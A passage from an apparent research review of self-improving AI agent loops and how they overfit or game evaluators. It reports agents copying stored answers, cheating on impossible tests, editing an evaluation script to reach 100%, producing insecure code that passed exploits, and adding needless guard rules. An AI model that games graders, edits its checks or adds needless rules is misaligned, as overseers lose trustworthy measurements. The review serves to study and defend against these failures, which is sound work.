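The labels weaken the result further, because human experts scored only 15 of the 54 directories and a model calibrated on their scores labelled the other 39. Wahi now describes the figures as agreement with reference labels, not with people. The judge's prompt reached 80% agreement on a tuning subset of 15 directories, but 51.9% on the full set. If those 15 were the human-scored ones, the judge matched 12 of the 15 expert scores and 16 of the 39 model labels. The judge may have overfitted to the small subset, or the labelling model may have scored differently from the experts. The published numbers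 are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

Earlier research gives some independent support for putting reasons first. *Leveraging LLMs for Dialogue Quality Measurement* (2024) compared both orders and found that analysis before rating did better on 85% of its evaluation metrics. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) removed the explanation. Without it, most judges became less reliable on an easier set of comparisons. On a harder set, weaker models often got much worse, but a few of the strongest held steady or improved slightly.

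The order of the score and the reasons can also change scores without making them more accurate. In *LLM as a Scorer* (2024), one version of GPT-4 gave dialogues an average score of 3.26 when the score came first and 5.34 when the reasons came first, although the reasons were similar. A rise like that would make an overly generous judge less accurate. Wahi therefore says the result does not show that changing the output order always works or that rubric changes are generally useless.

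*Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) proposes a stricter sequence. The judge first collects short notes with quotations from the source. The program then locks the notes, and the judge must score from them alone. This keeps the judge from rewriting the evidence to fit a particular score, though it can still choose quotations badly.

### Checks that outrank the AI grader

Wahi's remedy, a system called PROCTOR, keeps the models that propose changes from applying them. One model diagnoses the agent's failures and another drafts a revised prompt. Neither has tools or access to files. An orchestrator, the only component with tools, gives them the text they need and puts each proposed change through three stages.

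First, ordinary code checks the change against fixed rules. It rejects a change that adds more than one example or makes more than two edits to the instructions, though an approved restructuring can make up to five. It searches the new text for instructions to read files, browse or run commands. It also checks that the revised prompt can still be parsed and keeps the required output format.

An AI grader called the Teacher then reads any change that passes. Among other things, it assesses whether a new rule would hold for unfamiliar cases or only fits the test set. For example, it should accept a limit taken from a published standard but reject the same limit if it was inferred from three failed cases. If the Teacher approves, the orchestrator applies the change, reruns the suite and reverses the change if performance falls.

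The Teacher can reject a change that passed the mechanical checks, but it cannot overturn a rejection by those checks. This order also saves money. In the 100-case run, diagnosing, drafting and grading used about 15,000 tokens (the units of text that a model processes), while running the suite used about 45 million.

Google gives similar advice for AlphaEvolve, its system for evolving code. Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention* recommends checking that code outside the editable section has not changed and running each evolved function twice to see whether the outputs match. It also recommends hiding the scoring logic from the model and testing the winners on held-out data.

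The format check addresses broken prompts like the one with the deleted rubric, and the search for file instructions makes it harder for a prompt to direct an agent to stored answers. Vocabulary that the judge scores highly would pass both checks, and the same judge would then reward it when the suite is rerun. Deleting correct tax rules could also pass, since it improves agreement with the corrupted labels. In both cases, the Teacher would have to recognize the harmful change from its text.

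### Frozen cases and impossible cases

PROCTOR splits a suite into training and held-out cases once and keeps that split for the whole run. The models that propose changes never see the held-out cases. The orchestrator extracts only the overall held-out pass rate, so details of individual failures cannot leak into the prompt.

The study's best evidence of real improvement comes from its 100-case suite, where the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on 81 training cases and 10.5 points on 19 held-out cases. Wahi considers such similar gains unlikely to be a coincidence. However, the held-out gain amounts to two cases, and rerunning an unchanged suite could change the result by one case. Most of the suites had fewer than 20 cases, and suites that small had no held-out set.

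*Does Your Generalist Skill Optimizer Really Incentivize Agentic Tasks?* (2026) shows that selection can easily produce apparent gains. Two optimizers rewrote an agent's instructions, starting from a three-word text, with reported gains of 10.0 and 6.7 points on their development tasks. The researchers then replayed each optimizer's acceptance rule with unchanged candidates and found that chance produced gains that large with probabilities of 0.27 and 0.74. On the test tasks, the new instructions scored 60.0% and 68.0%, compared with 65.3% and 68.0% for the three-word text.

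A larger held-out set reduces the role of luck, but as Wahi points out, the same biased judge will reward the same shortcut on new cases. Catching wording that pleases the judge requires a different evaluator, such as a human reader or a separate measure of defects found. A measure of defects found showed that the gain from 23.1% to 80.0% was not a real improvement.

PROCTOR also plants cases that no honest agent should pass, called canaries. The idea came from an accidentally flawed case in the 47-case contract suite, whose reference answer treated the full stop in a standard preamble as a fatal compliance violation. No sensible reading of the contract leads to that answer, so an honest agent would score at most 46 out of 47. When agents scored 47, Wahi investigated and found that they had copied the stored answers. PROCTOR now audits a perfect score before accepting it.

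In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered the tests of existing coding benchmarks to contradict the written task and told agents to follow the task. An agent could pass only by violating its instructions, for instance by changing the tests or writing special code for a test input. GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks in one set based on SWE-bench, where each task had a single altered test.

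Their experiments also show why impossible cases are useful for prompt optimizers. On a set of short programming problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5's pass rate varied from 92% to 1% depending on the wording of the prompt. The same prompts made no statistically significant difference on the original problems. A loop that scored only the original problems could therefore adopt a prompt that encouraged cheating without any sign of it in the score.

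Impossible cases need testing too. Zhong and colleagues removed 8.8% of their single-change SWE-bench cases because either the original solution or an empty patch passed them. Wahi treats a passed canary as a warning rather than proof of cheating, since coincidence or an unrelated bug could also produce a pass. These cases also belong outside the main quality score, because otherwise the optimizer earns points for giving an answer that is wrong by design.

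### What the thirteen rejections included

Wahi counts 13 rejections or reversals across the roughly 50 rounds. Six changes lowered measured performance, three told an agent to read files or run commands, and two added too many examples. The other two were the placeholder that replaced the rubric and the impossible case that agents passed with stored answers. In the 100-case run, the checks rejected nothing.

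The study describes all 13 as bad promotions that the checks prevented, but its details do not support that for every case. According to the study, the loop did promote the gutted rubric, and a human found it later. The two changes rejected for adding too many examples may have been harmless, since the optimizer's instructions allowed three new examples per round while the mechanical check allowed one.

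The Teacher had mistakenly approved all six of the changes that were reversed. Each had also passed the mechanical checks, but the agent then did worse. On one suite, its score fell from 88.9% to 33.3%. The reruns caught these changes because scores fell, so a harmful change that raised the score would have survived this stage.

The mechanical checks also have gaps. The search for forbidden instructions catches only phrasings that someone listed in advance. The limit on edits applies to each round, so a prompt can still accumulate many narrow rules over time, and Wahi notes that a single edit can replace a large block of text. An agent could also avoid the alarm by deliberately failing the impossible case while cheating on the others, though Wahi has not observed this.

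Some of the judges' errors can't be fixed mechanically. In one contract, the agent flagged an illegal 36-month term with automatic renewal, but the judge failed the agent for overlooking a stray semicolon. No fixed rule in PROCTOR corrects a judge that gives the semicolon more weight than the illegal term. Wahi proposes dividing the judge's work among four roles. One gathers facts, one argues for a higher score, one argues for a lower score, and the fourth decides. Confirmed serious defects would automatically cap the score. Wahi has not tested this design.

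The optimizer can also game the Teacher. When the Teacher rejects a change, the optimizer sees the objections and may revise the proposal, with up to three attempts in total. The final version may be a better prompt, or it may only be better at satisfying the Teacher. Wahi limits the number of attempts partly for this reason, but the limit does not show whether the prompt has improved.

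## Scaffold searches that fitted the benchmark instead of the task

The AI judges in Wahi's loops had biases that an optimizer could exploit. Executable tests remove that weakness, but a scaffold can still raise its score by fitting the benchmark, for example by storing facts about the tasks used for selection or adapting to the quirks of one test program. The score can then overstate how well the agent would do on new tasks, even if the tests grade every run correctly.

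### How a benchmark gets into a scaffold

*Harmony Harness* (Yu, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) lists eleven overfitted edits to plant in working scaffolds as a test for an AI reviewer. The most obvious ones contain a name from the benchmark. One runs special code for listed task numbers, and another applies a handwritten repair recipe to any project with "libpng" in its path. Other edits contain no such name, such as setting the number of retries to whatever scored best on the search tasks, or stopping early when the test container returns a particular exit code. The hardest to spot are policies that sound reasonable, such as a prompt that tells the agent to expect a kind of bug that is common only in the search tasks.

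Real searches produce similar edits. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran several searches on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks. In one method, a model rewrote the scaffold separately for each task after reading the previous attempt. One agent had to count the tokens in a dataset and failed because it joined two fields before counting. The next version of the prompt required it to count the fields separately, and later versions named the dataset's configuration and columns. For a task that involved building a compiler, the prompt eventually specified the exact version of a program to install. Both tasks went from fail to pass. Wang, Zhu and colleagues conclude that most of the edits recorded fixes for specific tasks instead of general strategies.

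Such knowledge is useful to an agent that will keep working in the same place. A company's coding agent, for example, should know how to build the company's software. This knowledge becomes a problem when researchers take the higher score as evidence that the agent would also do better elsewhere.

### A perfect score for insecure code

Yu and colleagues developed a loop designed to make agents write code that is both functional and secure. They tested it on SecRepoBench, where an agent has to fill in a section of code removed from a real C or C++ project. Unit tests check that the program works, and a prepared exploit (an input that triggers a known vulnerability) checks whether the new code is secure. They ran the search on 30 tasks and held out two more sets of 30 for testing, one with the same types of crash as the search tasks and one with unfamiliar types.

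In one variant of this system, the model that proposed edits could read the grader's raw error output, and the loop accepted any new version whose functional pass rate did not fall. The reported result was that all 30 programs worked and all 30 exploits failed. The starting scaffold had produced functional and secure code on 46.7% of the same tasks. Yu and colleagues inspected the code the winning scaffold produced and found that it was not secure.

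They present this as a run they carried out, not a hypothetical risk. They do not show any of the insecure code or explain how it blocked all 30 exploits. They write that the security this scaffold transferred was "nothing", but they give no held-out scores for it.

One plausible explanation is that the code blocked the prepared inputs without repairing the bugs. A program can reject one malicious file, or disable the function that reads it, and still be vulnerable to a slightly different file. The raw error output may have given the proposer enough information to steer agents towards such fixes. That would be evaluator gaming, because the gain would disappear if the evaluator used more varied exploits. If the scaffold stored fixes for the 30 search tasks, it also overfitted to those tasks.

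The variant changed both the feedback and the rule for accepting versions, so the run does not establish which change caused the failure. Yu and colleagues blame the acceptance rule for relying on scores from the tasks the proposer was optimizing. That cannot be the whole explanation, because their standard system also selects scaffolds on the search tasks and did not reach 100%.

The agents ran in isolated containers, and the system restored the scoring files after every edit, so the loop did not get its perfect score by editing the grader. In a separate test, Yu and colleagues removed these protections. The agent edited the evaluation script, and the reported score was 100% on every measure. Yu and colleagues do not say how many times they ran this test.

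In the same passage, Yu and colleagues warn about Meta-Harness, a method by Lee and colleagues (2026) in which a model rewrites a whole scaffold after reading earlier versions, their scores and records of their runs. Its code has no hard constraint that protects the scoring files, so any protection has to come from outside. Yu and colleagues call the danger "not hypothetical", but they report no run in which Meta-Harness edited a grader. The best combined score they measured for it on the search tasks was 56.7%, which does not suggest a disabled evaluator.

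### Repair recipes for one set of bugs

Yu and colleagues ran the Darwin Gödel Machine's released code on SecRepoBench, combining functionality and security into one score, and found that it overfitted. They repeatedly found versions that hard-coded the crash types of the search tasks. One assumed that every bug was a read past the end of a block of memory, reached through the code that decodes UTF-8 text. Another tried a fixed series of repairs that only made sense for writes past the end. These assumptions were correct often enough on the search tasks that the loop kept these versions.

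The best version raised security on the search tasks from 56.7% to 76.7%. On both held-out sets, it scored the same as the starting scaffold, with 66.7% for familiar crash types and 46.7% for unfamiliar ones. The gain on the search tasks was only six tasks, so luck could explain the scores on their own, but the hard-coded repairs make overfitting the better explanation. The researchers who made this comparison were promoting a competing system, and they do not say how many versions contained hard-coded repairs.

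### Scores that cannot be subtracted

Yu and colleagues report 93.3% security for their own system on the search tasks, but say that this figure is not evidence on its own. They rely instead on the system's held-out scores of 86.7% for familiar crash types and 66.7% for unfamiliar ones. The 93.3% figure includes any code that blocks the exploit, even if the program no longer works, while the held-out scores include only code that is both functional and secure, so the difference between them does not measure overfitting.

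If *f* is the share of functional solutions and *s* the share of secure ones, the share *j* that are both must satisfy

max(0, *f* + *s* − 1) ≤ *j* ≤ min(*f*, *s*)

On the held-out tasks with familiar crash types, *f* was 86.7% and *s* was 93.3%. The combined score therefore had to be between 80.0% and 86.7%, and it was 86.7%. Security was no lower than on the search tasks.

| Tasks | Secure, starting scaffold | Secure, final scaffold | Functional and secure, starting scaffold | Functional and secure, final scaffold |
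|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 56.7% | 93.3% | 46.7% | 76.7% |
| Held-out, familiar crash types | 66.7% | 93.3% | 50.0% | 86.7% |
| Held-out, unfamiliar crash types | 46.7% | 66.7% | 36.7% | 66.7% |

Comparing the three sets on the same measure still requires care, because they differ in difficulty. The starting scaffold scored 10 points lower on security for unfamiliar crash types than for the search tasks. Comparing gains over the starting scaffold corrects for some of this. Security rose by 36.6 points on the search tasks, 26.6 on familiar crash types and 20.0 on unfamiliar ones. The combined score rose by 30.0, 36.7 and 30.0 points, respectively. Part of the security gain was therefore specific to the search tasks, but the gain in the combined score was no smaller on the other two sets.

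With 30 tasks, each is worth 3.3 points, so small differences mean little. Yu and colleagues say their figures are averages over three runs but do not report how much the runs varied. All 54 rates in their main SecRepoBench comparison are whole multiples of one thirtieth, as they would be after a single run. Averages of three runs with different results would usually fall between those multiples.

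Tests on a second benchmark give stronger evidence that Harmony Harness learned something general. The version developed on SecRepoBench scored 57.1% on BaxBench, where agents write complete web backends, compared with 42.9% for the starting scaffold. Meta-Harness fell to 39.3% in the same test. Harmony Harness drops the files it has labelled as specific to the old benchmark when it moves to a new one, which probably helps.

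### The Darwin Gödel Machine on Polyglot

Zhang and colleagues' original experiments with the Darwin Gödel Machine allow another test for overfitting. In one run, the loop selected agents using 50 tasks from Polyglot, a benchmark of 225 short programming exercises in several languages. The best agent solved 38.0% of those tasks, compared with 14.0% for the starting agent. On the full benchmark, the best agent solved 30.7% and the starting agent 14.2%.

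The agent did 7.3 points better on the selection tasks than on the whole benchmark. To judge whether that gap is large, suppose the 50 tasks were a random sample and the agent's true success rate was 30.7%. The standard error, the typical size of a chance deviation, would be

√(0.307 × 0.693 / 50) ≈ 0.065

or 6.5 points. The gap is only 1.1 standard errors, and chance would produce one at least that large about a quarter of the time.

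The full benchmark probably includes the 50 selection tasks, which would hide part of the difference. If it does, and if both percentages count the same attempts, the final agent solved 19 of the 50 selection tasks and 50 of the other 175, or 28.6%. That is 9.4 points lower than its success rate on the selection tasks. The standard error of this gap is about 7.4 points, so it could still be due to chance.

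Some gap would be likely even if the scaffold contained nothing specific to those 50 tasks, because choosing the best of many agents favours lucky ones. By the same count, the number of other tasks solved doubled from 25 to 50 out of 175, a gain of about 14 points, compared with 24 on the selection tasks. Overfitting may have inflated the score, but it cannot explain most of the improvement.

### Moving agents between benchmarks

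A gain on other Polyglot exercises could still depend on Polyglot's format, so Zhang and colleagues also ran each evolved agent on the benchmark they hadn't used to develop it.

| Agent | Score on SWE-bench | Score on Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.2% |
| Best agent from the SWE-bench run | 50.0% | 28.9% |
| Best agent from the Polyglot run | 24.5% | 30.7% |

They interpret the results as evidence that the loop finds generally useful improvements. The agent from the SWE-bench run is good evidence for this. It gained 14.7 points on Polyglot, almost as much as the agent developed on Polyglot, which gained 16.5. Polyglot tasks played no part in its selection, so it could not have memorized them.

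The evidence in the other direction is much weaker. The agent developed on Polyglot gained 4.5 points on SWE-bench, compared with 30.0 for the agent developed on SWE-bench itself. If both agents attempted the 200 tasks of the main run, the 4.5-point gain is nine additional tasks, or roughly one standard error.

Overfitting to Polyglot is one explanation for the difference. Another is that the two benchmarks require different skills. SWE-bench tasks involve large software projects in which an agent has to find the relevant code, whereas Polyglot exercises are small. A search on Polyglot is therefore unlikely to produce better ways to navigate files, but precise editing tools that help in a large project may also help with a small exercise. The Polyglot run also selected agents on fewer tasks, so it had less information for choosing between them.

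The 50.0% score may be somewhat inflated because the loop selected agents using the same SWE-bench tasks on which they were scored. The size of any inflation is unknown without a SWE-bench score on tasks the loop did not use. The 28.9% on Polyglot is therefore better evidence of general improvement.

Transfer was much worse when Yu and colleagues ran the system on SecRepoBench, using a different frozen model, fewer tasks and a score that included security. The number of tasks it passed functionally rose by two on the search set and fell by one on each held-out set. The same loop can evidently find general tools in one setting and hard-code repairs in another, so good transfer in one run doesn't guarantee good transfer in the next.

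### More attempts or a better scaffold

A search also gives an agent more chances to solve each task, because each version of the scaffold makes its own attempt and one may succeed by luck. To separate this effect from real improvement, Wang, Zhu and colleagues compared scaffold search with simpler ways of using the same number of attempts. They used three frozen models (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini) and averaged two runs of each method.

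When the tests were available to guide the search and choose the winner, the improved scaffold solved 69.7% of the tasks in a single attempt, compared with 67.6% for the starting scaffold. Five independent attempts with the unchanged scaffold solved 82.0%, counting a task as solved if any attempt passed. That comparison favours repeated attempts, because the tests picked out the successful one afterwards. A fairer comparison also counts a task as solved if any of the search's five scaffold versions solved it. The search then reached 79.0%, still slightly below repeated attempts. Letting the agent revise its previous answer, with the scaffold unchanged, reached 87.1%.

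Without access to the tests, the search lowered the average score from 68.2% to 67.4%. GPT-5.4's score fell from 75.3% to 69.7%. Making five independent attempts and having the model itself choose the best answer still raised the average to 72.3%.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues then split the benchmark into 45 training tasks, 10 validation tasks and 34 held-out tasks. On the held-out tasks, the selected scaffolds gained 1.2 points with Claude Opus 4.6, made no difference with GPT-5.4 and lost 1.4 points with GPT-5.4 mini. The average score stayed at 63.2%. Doubling the search budget for Claude Opus 4.6 did not help.

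They interpret this as a sign of severe overfitting, but their results support the weaker conclusion that the search found little that worked on new tasks. The gain on the tasks used for the search was only 2.1 points, so there was little improvement to lose. With two runs on 34 tasks, a change of one or two points corresponds to about one attempt per model. The search may still have memorized fixes, as the edits suggest.

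Their setup also limits the conclusion. They used a method called Agentic Harness Engineering but disabled the component that searches the internet for existing scaffolds, because it could import solutions already fitted to the benchmark. They also note that a shell and a short prompt are enough for most of the solvable tasks on Terminal-Bench, which leaves little for a better scaffold to improve.

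The results were much better on games. On the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, letting the agent rewrite its memory, skills and tools while playing raised Claude Opus 4.8's score from 43.3% to 77.5% and GPT-5.6 Terra's from 21.1% to 38.2%. In one game, when GPT-5.6 Terra could update only its memory, it misread symbols on the screen and completed one level in 1,415 actions. When it could also write tools, it wrote one that compared the symbols pixel by pixel, and it completed all six levels in 256 actions.

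These scaffolds adapted to one game at a time, and Wang, Zhu and colleagues did not claim that they would transfer to other games. The task was to learn the peculiarities of a game. The gains are good evidence that rewriting a scaffold can help, but they do not show whether a rewrite generalizes.

### A held-out set that helps to choose the winner

*Self-Harness* (2026) reports more encouraging results, with final scaffolds that improved scores on both the search tasks and a held-out set in all nine combinations of model and benchmark. The largest gain was 40.6 points, from 44.4% to 85.0%, for GLM-5 on AppWorld. In four combinations, the relative gain was larger on the held-out tasks than on the search tasks.

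However, the loop seems to have used both sets to decide which changes to keep. A check rejected edits that improved one set at the expense of the other. The proposer did not use the held-out failures, which made it harder to write fixes for those tasks, but the held-out scores still influenced selection. The lack of any decline on the held-out set is therefore partly due to this check. Selection alone is unlikely to explain a gain as large as 40.6 points, but a third set of unused tasks would give a better estimate of the gain.

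### Gains that depend on the model using the scaffold

Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit* by scoring each task before the loop learned from it. They divided three benchmarks into batches. After an agent attempted a batch, an evolver (the model that edits the scaffold) used the records to update the agent's skills, which are written procedures stored in files. On one benchmark, the evolver also updated prompts and memories. The agent then used the new scaffold on the next batch.

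Under this procedure, a stored answer cannot raise the score of the task it came from. Benchmark-specific habits can still help, because later batches come from the same benchmark and use the same test program. Lin and colleagues did not measure overfitting or gaming, so both may have contributed to their gains.

They mainly asked whether the model that edits the scaffold (the evolver) matters more than the model that uses it. They tested seven models as the evolver for the same three agents. On each benchmark, the average gains from the best and worst evolvers differed by at most 3.1 points. The small Qwen3.5-9B produced the largest gain on SkillsBench, at 3.8 points, while Claude Opus 4.6 produced 2.3. These differences may be too small to rank the evolvers, given how much scores vary when an unchanged agent is rerun.

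The model using the scaffold made a much larger difference. On SWE-bench Verified, Qwen3-235B gained 19.3 points from a base of 20.7%, Claude Opus 4.6 gained 2.6 from 74.2%, and the weaker Qwen3-32B gained 4.4 from 3.6%. These gains are somewhat inflated because Lin and colleagues report the best result from three evolvers for each agent.

On SkillsBench, Qwen3-32B loaded a skill in 25.1% of its attempts, and an AI judge found that it followed the instructions in 14.2% of those cases. Qwen3-235B loaded skills in 96.1% of attempts but followed them in 35.0% of those cases. A scaffold with nothing specific to a benchmark can therefore still lose its advantage when moved to another model, because the new model may not use it properly. A poor result after changing models is weak evidence of overfitting unless researchers also check whether the new model followed the scaffold.

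### A guard against a failure that never happened

A search can also build rules around patterns that have nothing to do with the task. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Guardrails*, tested this with a small board game in which the correct decision was to leave the scaffold unchanged. They gave a model the records of 12 games and a menu of four possible additions to the scaffold, including a guard that blocked a "special-rule violation". In the main test, every recorded move was legal and labelled as legal, but in some games a player returned to the same square.

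In 15 of 60 runs, the model added the guard and cited a violation that had not occurred. It usually treated the repeated square as a breach of a rule, as it might be in other board games. The model added the guard in none of the 60 runs where the records contained no repeated squares, and in every run where they contained a real violation.

The error depended heavily on the model and the wording. GLM-5.1 accounted for 11 of the 15 cases, and two of the five models never made the mistake. Adding a sentence stating that the rules were complete reduced the total to zero, as did replacing an instruction that described the records as "failing games" with a neutral one. Patterns that did not resemble a familiar rule, such as moves in the same column, produced no cases in 180 runs.

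Wang, Chen and colleagues also ran a four-round loop that could only add guards. When the loop accepted any change that did not lower the score, the unnecessary guard was in 1 of 60 runs after the first round and 11 after the fourth. The instructions in this test were neutral and reported a perfect score, so the pressure to keep adding guards seems to have been enough to cause the increase. Requiring a higher score reduced the number to 2, since the unnecessary guard could then enter only alongside a useful change. When a guard had to fix a specific failure that the evaluator could confirm, the loop never added the unnecessary one and still adopted the useful guards in all 60 runs.

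The researchers say this is not reward hacking, and it does not meet this report's definition of evaluator gaming either. The score was already perfect, and the guard did not change it. It is also not overfitting, since there was no gain that could vanish on other tasks. The scaffold gained a rule with no basis in the task, and the loop had no reason to remove it because doing so would not have raised the score.

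The experiment used a fixed menu and one type of game, so its rates do not predict how often a coding agent would add needless checks. But it illustrates why a search that keeps harmless-looking edits can fill a scaffold with them. In a real agent, a needless check might slow it down or block a legitimate action that never came up in the search tasks.

### Benchmarks with faults of their own

Several of these searches used benchmarks that contained errors. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, one of the benchmarks that Lin and colleagues used. OpenAI examined 138 tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them (about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark's 500) had tests that rejected correct solutions. It also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training.

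A test that rejects correct solutions lowers an agent's score at first, but a scaffold search can exploit it. If the test accepts only one way of writing a fix, the search can raise the score by steering the agent towards that way, without making it any better at repairing software. A new prompt could also raise the score by helping the frozen model recall a published fix that it had already seen in training.

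Terminal-Bench had similar problems. According to Wang, Zhu and colleagues, version 2.1 repaired 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0, including some whose instructions did not match their tests. Some of the results in *Self-Harness* come from version 2.0. BenchJack, an audit of agent benchmarks, found more generally that scoring often relied on output the agent could influence.

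## An audit of published self-improvement runs

Researchers found most of the known cases by looking closely at a result in a system they were running themselves. Versions with ordinary scores get less attention, so these cases give little idea of how common such edits are. In *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (September 2026), Wang, Zhang and Shao had a language model read the changes in the released runs of five systems. The model flagged at least one edit in 18% to 85% of iterations, depending on the system. A flagged edit did not necessarily raise a score, and the model makes mistakes.

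### The five systems

*Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (ADAS; Hu, Lu and Clune, 2024) uses a fixed designer, a language model that reads an archive of earlier agents, describes an idea for a new one and programs it. The model reviews each design twice for novelty and can refine it up to five times before the new agent joins the archive with its score.

*AFlow* (2024), by Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, searches for workflows, which are programs that determine how an agent calls its model and uses the replies. The search forms a tree in which each node is a complete workflow. In each round, a language model rewrites a chosen workflow, and the search scores the result on a validation set. Any round can restart from a blank template, which helps the search avoid getting stuck on an early idea.

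The Darwin Gödel Machine lets a coding agent patch its own code, and HyperAgents also lets the agent modify the procedure that proposes the patches.

The fifth system is a boundary case because it does not rewrite its own scaffold. *ScientistOne* (Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated researcher that reads the literature, develops solutions in parallel branches and writes a paper about the best one. Its main tasks come from computer systems research, such as scheduling database transactions so that they finish sooner. The system's agents do edit the task's workspace and shared settings, so they can still interfere with how a solution runs.

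### HyperAgents and its editable improver

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, o1 diagnosed each failure using a prompt that no agent could change. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) removed that restriction. Each of its agents is a program containing a task agent, which attempts the tasks, and a meta agent, which rewrites the program, including the meta agent's own code. The first meta agent's only instruction was to modify any part of the code at a given location. It also had access to earlier agents' results.

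The researchers tested whether the meta agents had become better at improving other agents. They took agents from runs on paper review and robot control and gave them an unfamiliar task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. They froze each meta agent and gave it 50 rounds to produce better graders. The best graders reached a median accuracy of 63%, compared with 0% for those produced by the original meta agent. Transferring only the meta agent gave a gain of 62 points, while transferring only the task agent gave 10.

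The original grader scored 0% because its answers were in the wrong format, so the comparison exaggerates the difference in grading skill. Some of the gain may have come from learning the correct format. Still, the test shows that an improved meta agent can be useful on a task it was not developed for.

HyperAgents can edit the prompts, tools, memory, logs, error handling and control flow of both parts, along with the code that extracts an answer from the model's output. The evaluator, task data, frozen model and number of rounds stay fixed, as does the rule for choosing parents, except in one side experiment. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues say they set this boundary partly to prevent evaluation gaming.

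In the side experiment, the meta agent could rewrite the rule for choosing parents, which initially picked at random. In all five runs, it soon replaced this rule with ones that balanced choosing high-scoring parents against choosing rarely used ones. The final agents averaged 0.491 on held-out tasks, compared with 0.428 for random choice and 0.532 for the researchers' own rule. The experiment shows that a loop can take over part of its own selection process, but it does not establish that the agents found a better rule, because these differences could be due to chance.

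The paper's safety discussion describes gaming as a risk but reports no instance of it. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that hiding the test tasks prevents leaks but does not stop an agent from exploiting the score used during the search. They recommend varied and regularly refreshed evaluations, additional measures and human oversight.

A useful rule can be hard to distinguish from a shortcut. In one paper-review task, an agent had to predict whether a conference had accepted a paper. One version of the agent accepted 94% of papers and got 52% of the decisions right. In response, the meta agent introduced a protocol with a target acceptance rate of about 40%. A quota close to the true acceptance rate can improve predictions without improving the agent's judgement of any paper.

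That is legitimate if the task is to predict past decisions, as the researchers describe it. It would be misleading as evidence that the agent reviews papers well, which they don't claim. They suggest that future tests control for acceptance rates and for the model's memory of public decisions.

### Where an edit acts and what it breaks

Wang, Zhang and Shao label each suspicious edit in two ways. One label records where in the improvement loop the edit acts:

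- Execution sets up and runs a version of the agent.
- Evaluation turns its output into scores or judgements.
- Selection decides which versions to keep.
- Recording stores results, versions and decisions.
- Propagation supplies code, memory or records to later rounds.

The label depends on what the code does, regardless of which file contains it. For example, a line that saves a score is labeled "recording" even if it is in the agent's main program.

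The other label identifies which of seven obligations the edit breaks. The examples in the table illustrate the definitions and are not findings from the audit.

| Obligation | Condition that must hold | Example of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement validity | A measurement supports the conclusion drawn from it | Using the length of an answer as a measure of its accuracy |
| Representational fidelity | A record matches what it represents | Saving an invented score |
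| Procedural integrity | A computation or decision follows its required procedure | Skipping a required check before accepting a version |
| Authorization and access boundaries | Actions and resources stay within permitted limits | Reading held-out answers |
| Protected artifact and state integrity | A protected object keeps its required contents | Changing a protected test file |
| Provenance and source attribution | Each item is linked to the correct source, run and version | Attaching one version's score to another |
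| Required-set completeness | Every required item is present when needed | Leaving failed tasks out of an average |

The researchers introduce the scheme with the example of a large, mostly harmless scaffold change in which two lines replace the overall accuracy with a fixed 1.0 just before the program saves it. They label this edit "recording and representational fidelity" because the saved value is wrong, though the measurement may have been correct.

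This example appears as an illustration, and the main text does not state whether it came from a real run or was planted for a test. It is therefore not evidence that any of the five systems gave itself a perfect score. Even in a real run, the edit's effect would depend on how the loop used the saved value. The edit would be evaluator gaming if the loop used that value to choose parents, but it would leave a false record without affecting selection if the loop used a separate copy of the true score.

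The definition of tampering is also inconsistent. In one passage, it means raising measured performance without a matching gain in ability, which is close to evaluator gaming. But under the labelling rules, the model's intent and any benefit to the new version are explicitly irrelevant. An edit that attaches the wrong version number to a log would qualify even if it lowered the score. The prevalence figures are based on these broader rules, so they do not measure how often the agents gamed their evaluators.

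Ordinary error handling can also break representational fidelity. The code in Wahi's study that replaced unreadable judgements with a 3 would do so, because nobody had given those scores. A programmer might write such code only to prevent a crash. A reviewer would be right to object to it, but calling it "tampering" suggests a purpose that the labels do not establish.

### Testing auditors on planted edits

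Real scaffold changes have no verified labels, so Wang, Zhang and Shao planted edits whose labels they had specified in advance. They started with recorded changes from AFlow, the Darwin Gödel Machine and HyperAgents. For each change, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote one to five pairs of edits. Both edits in a pair went in the same place and appeared to serve the same purpose, but only one broke an obligation.

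GPT-5.6 Sol wrote both the tampering edits and the harmless ones, so it is harder to pass the test by recognizing the model's writing style. Related models may still have an advantage because they may share its idea of what tampering looks like. However, Claude Opus 5, which is from a different model family, also did well, so this advantage cannot fully explain the high scores.

The prompt for GPT-5.6 Sol included real examples of tampering that the researchers had identified by hand in published runs, so some of the evidence for tampering predates the AI audit. The main text omits how many examples there were and whether any of them raised a score.

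In the easier of two tests, an auditor received a scaffold change and specific line numbers, and had to decide whether those lines were tampering. Claude Opus 5 did best, with 90.4% accuracy. In the harder test, the auditor had to find the tampered lines itself, as it would in a real audit. The table gives results from the harder test for some of the models. Recall is the share of planted tampering that the auditor found, and the false-positive rate is the share of planted harmless edits that it flagged. Both are averages of the rates for individual scaffold changes.

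| Auditor | Recall | False-positive rate | Cost of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 24.8% | 0.2% | $14.70 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 84.2% | 9.4% | $168.90 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 74.9% | 6.3% | $7.90 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 79.0% | 6.2% | $93.00 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86.7% | 9.3% | $244.00 |

The researchers chose Luna for the real audit because it was cheap and reasonably accurate. Terra found more of the tampering with a nearly identical false-positive rate. At the test's average price, Terra would have cost less than $50 for the audit's roughly 890 iterations, so price was a weak reason to prefer Luna.

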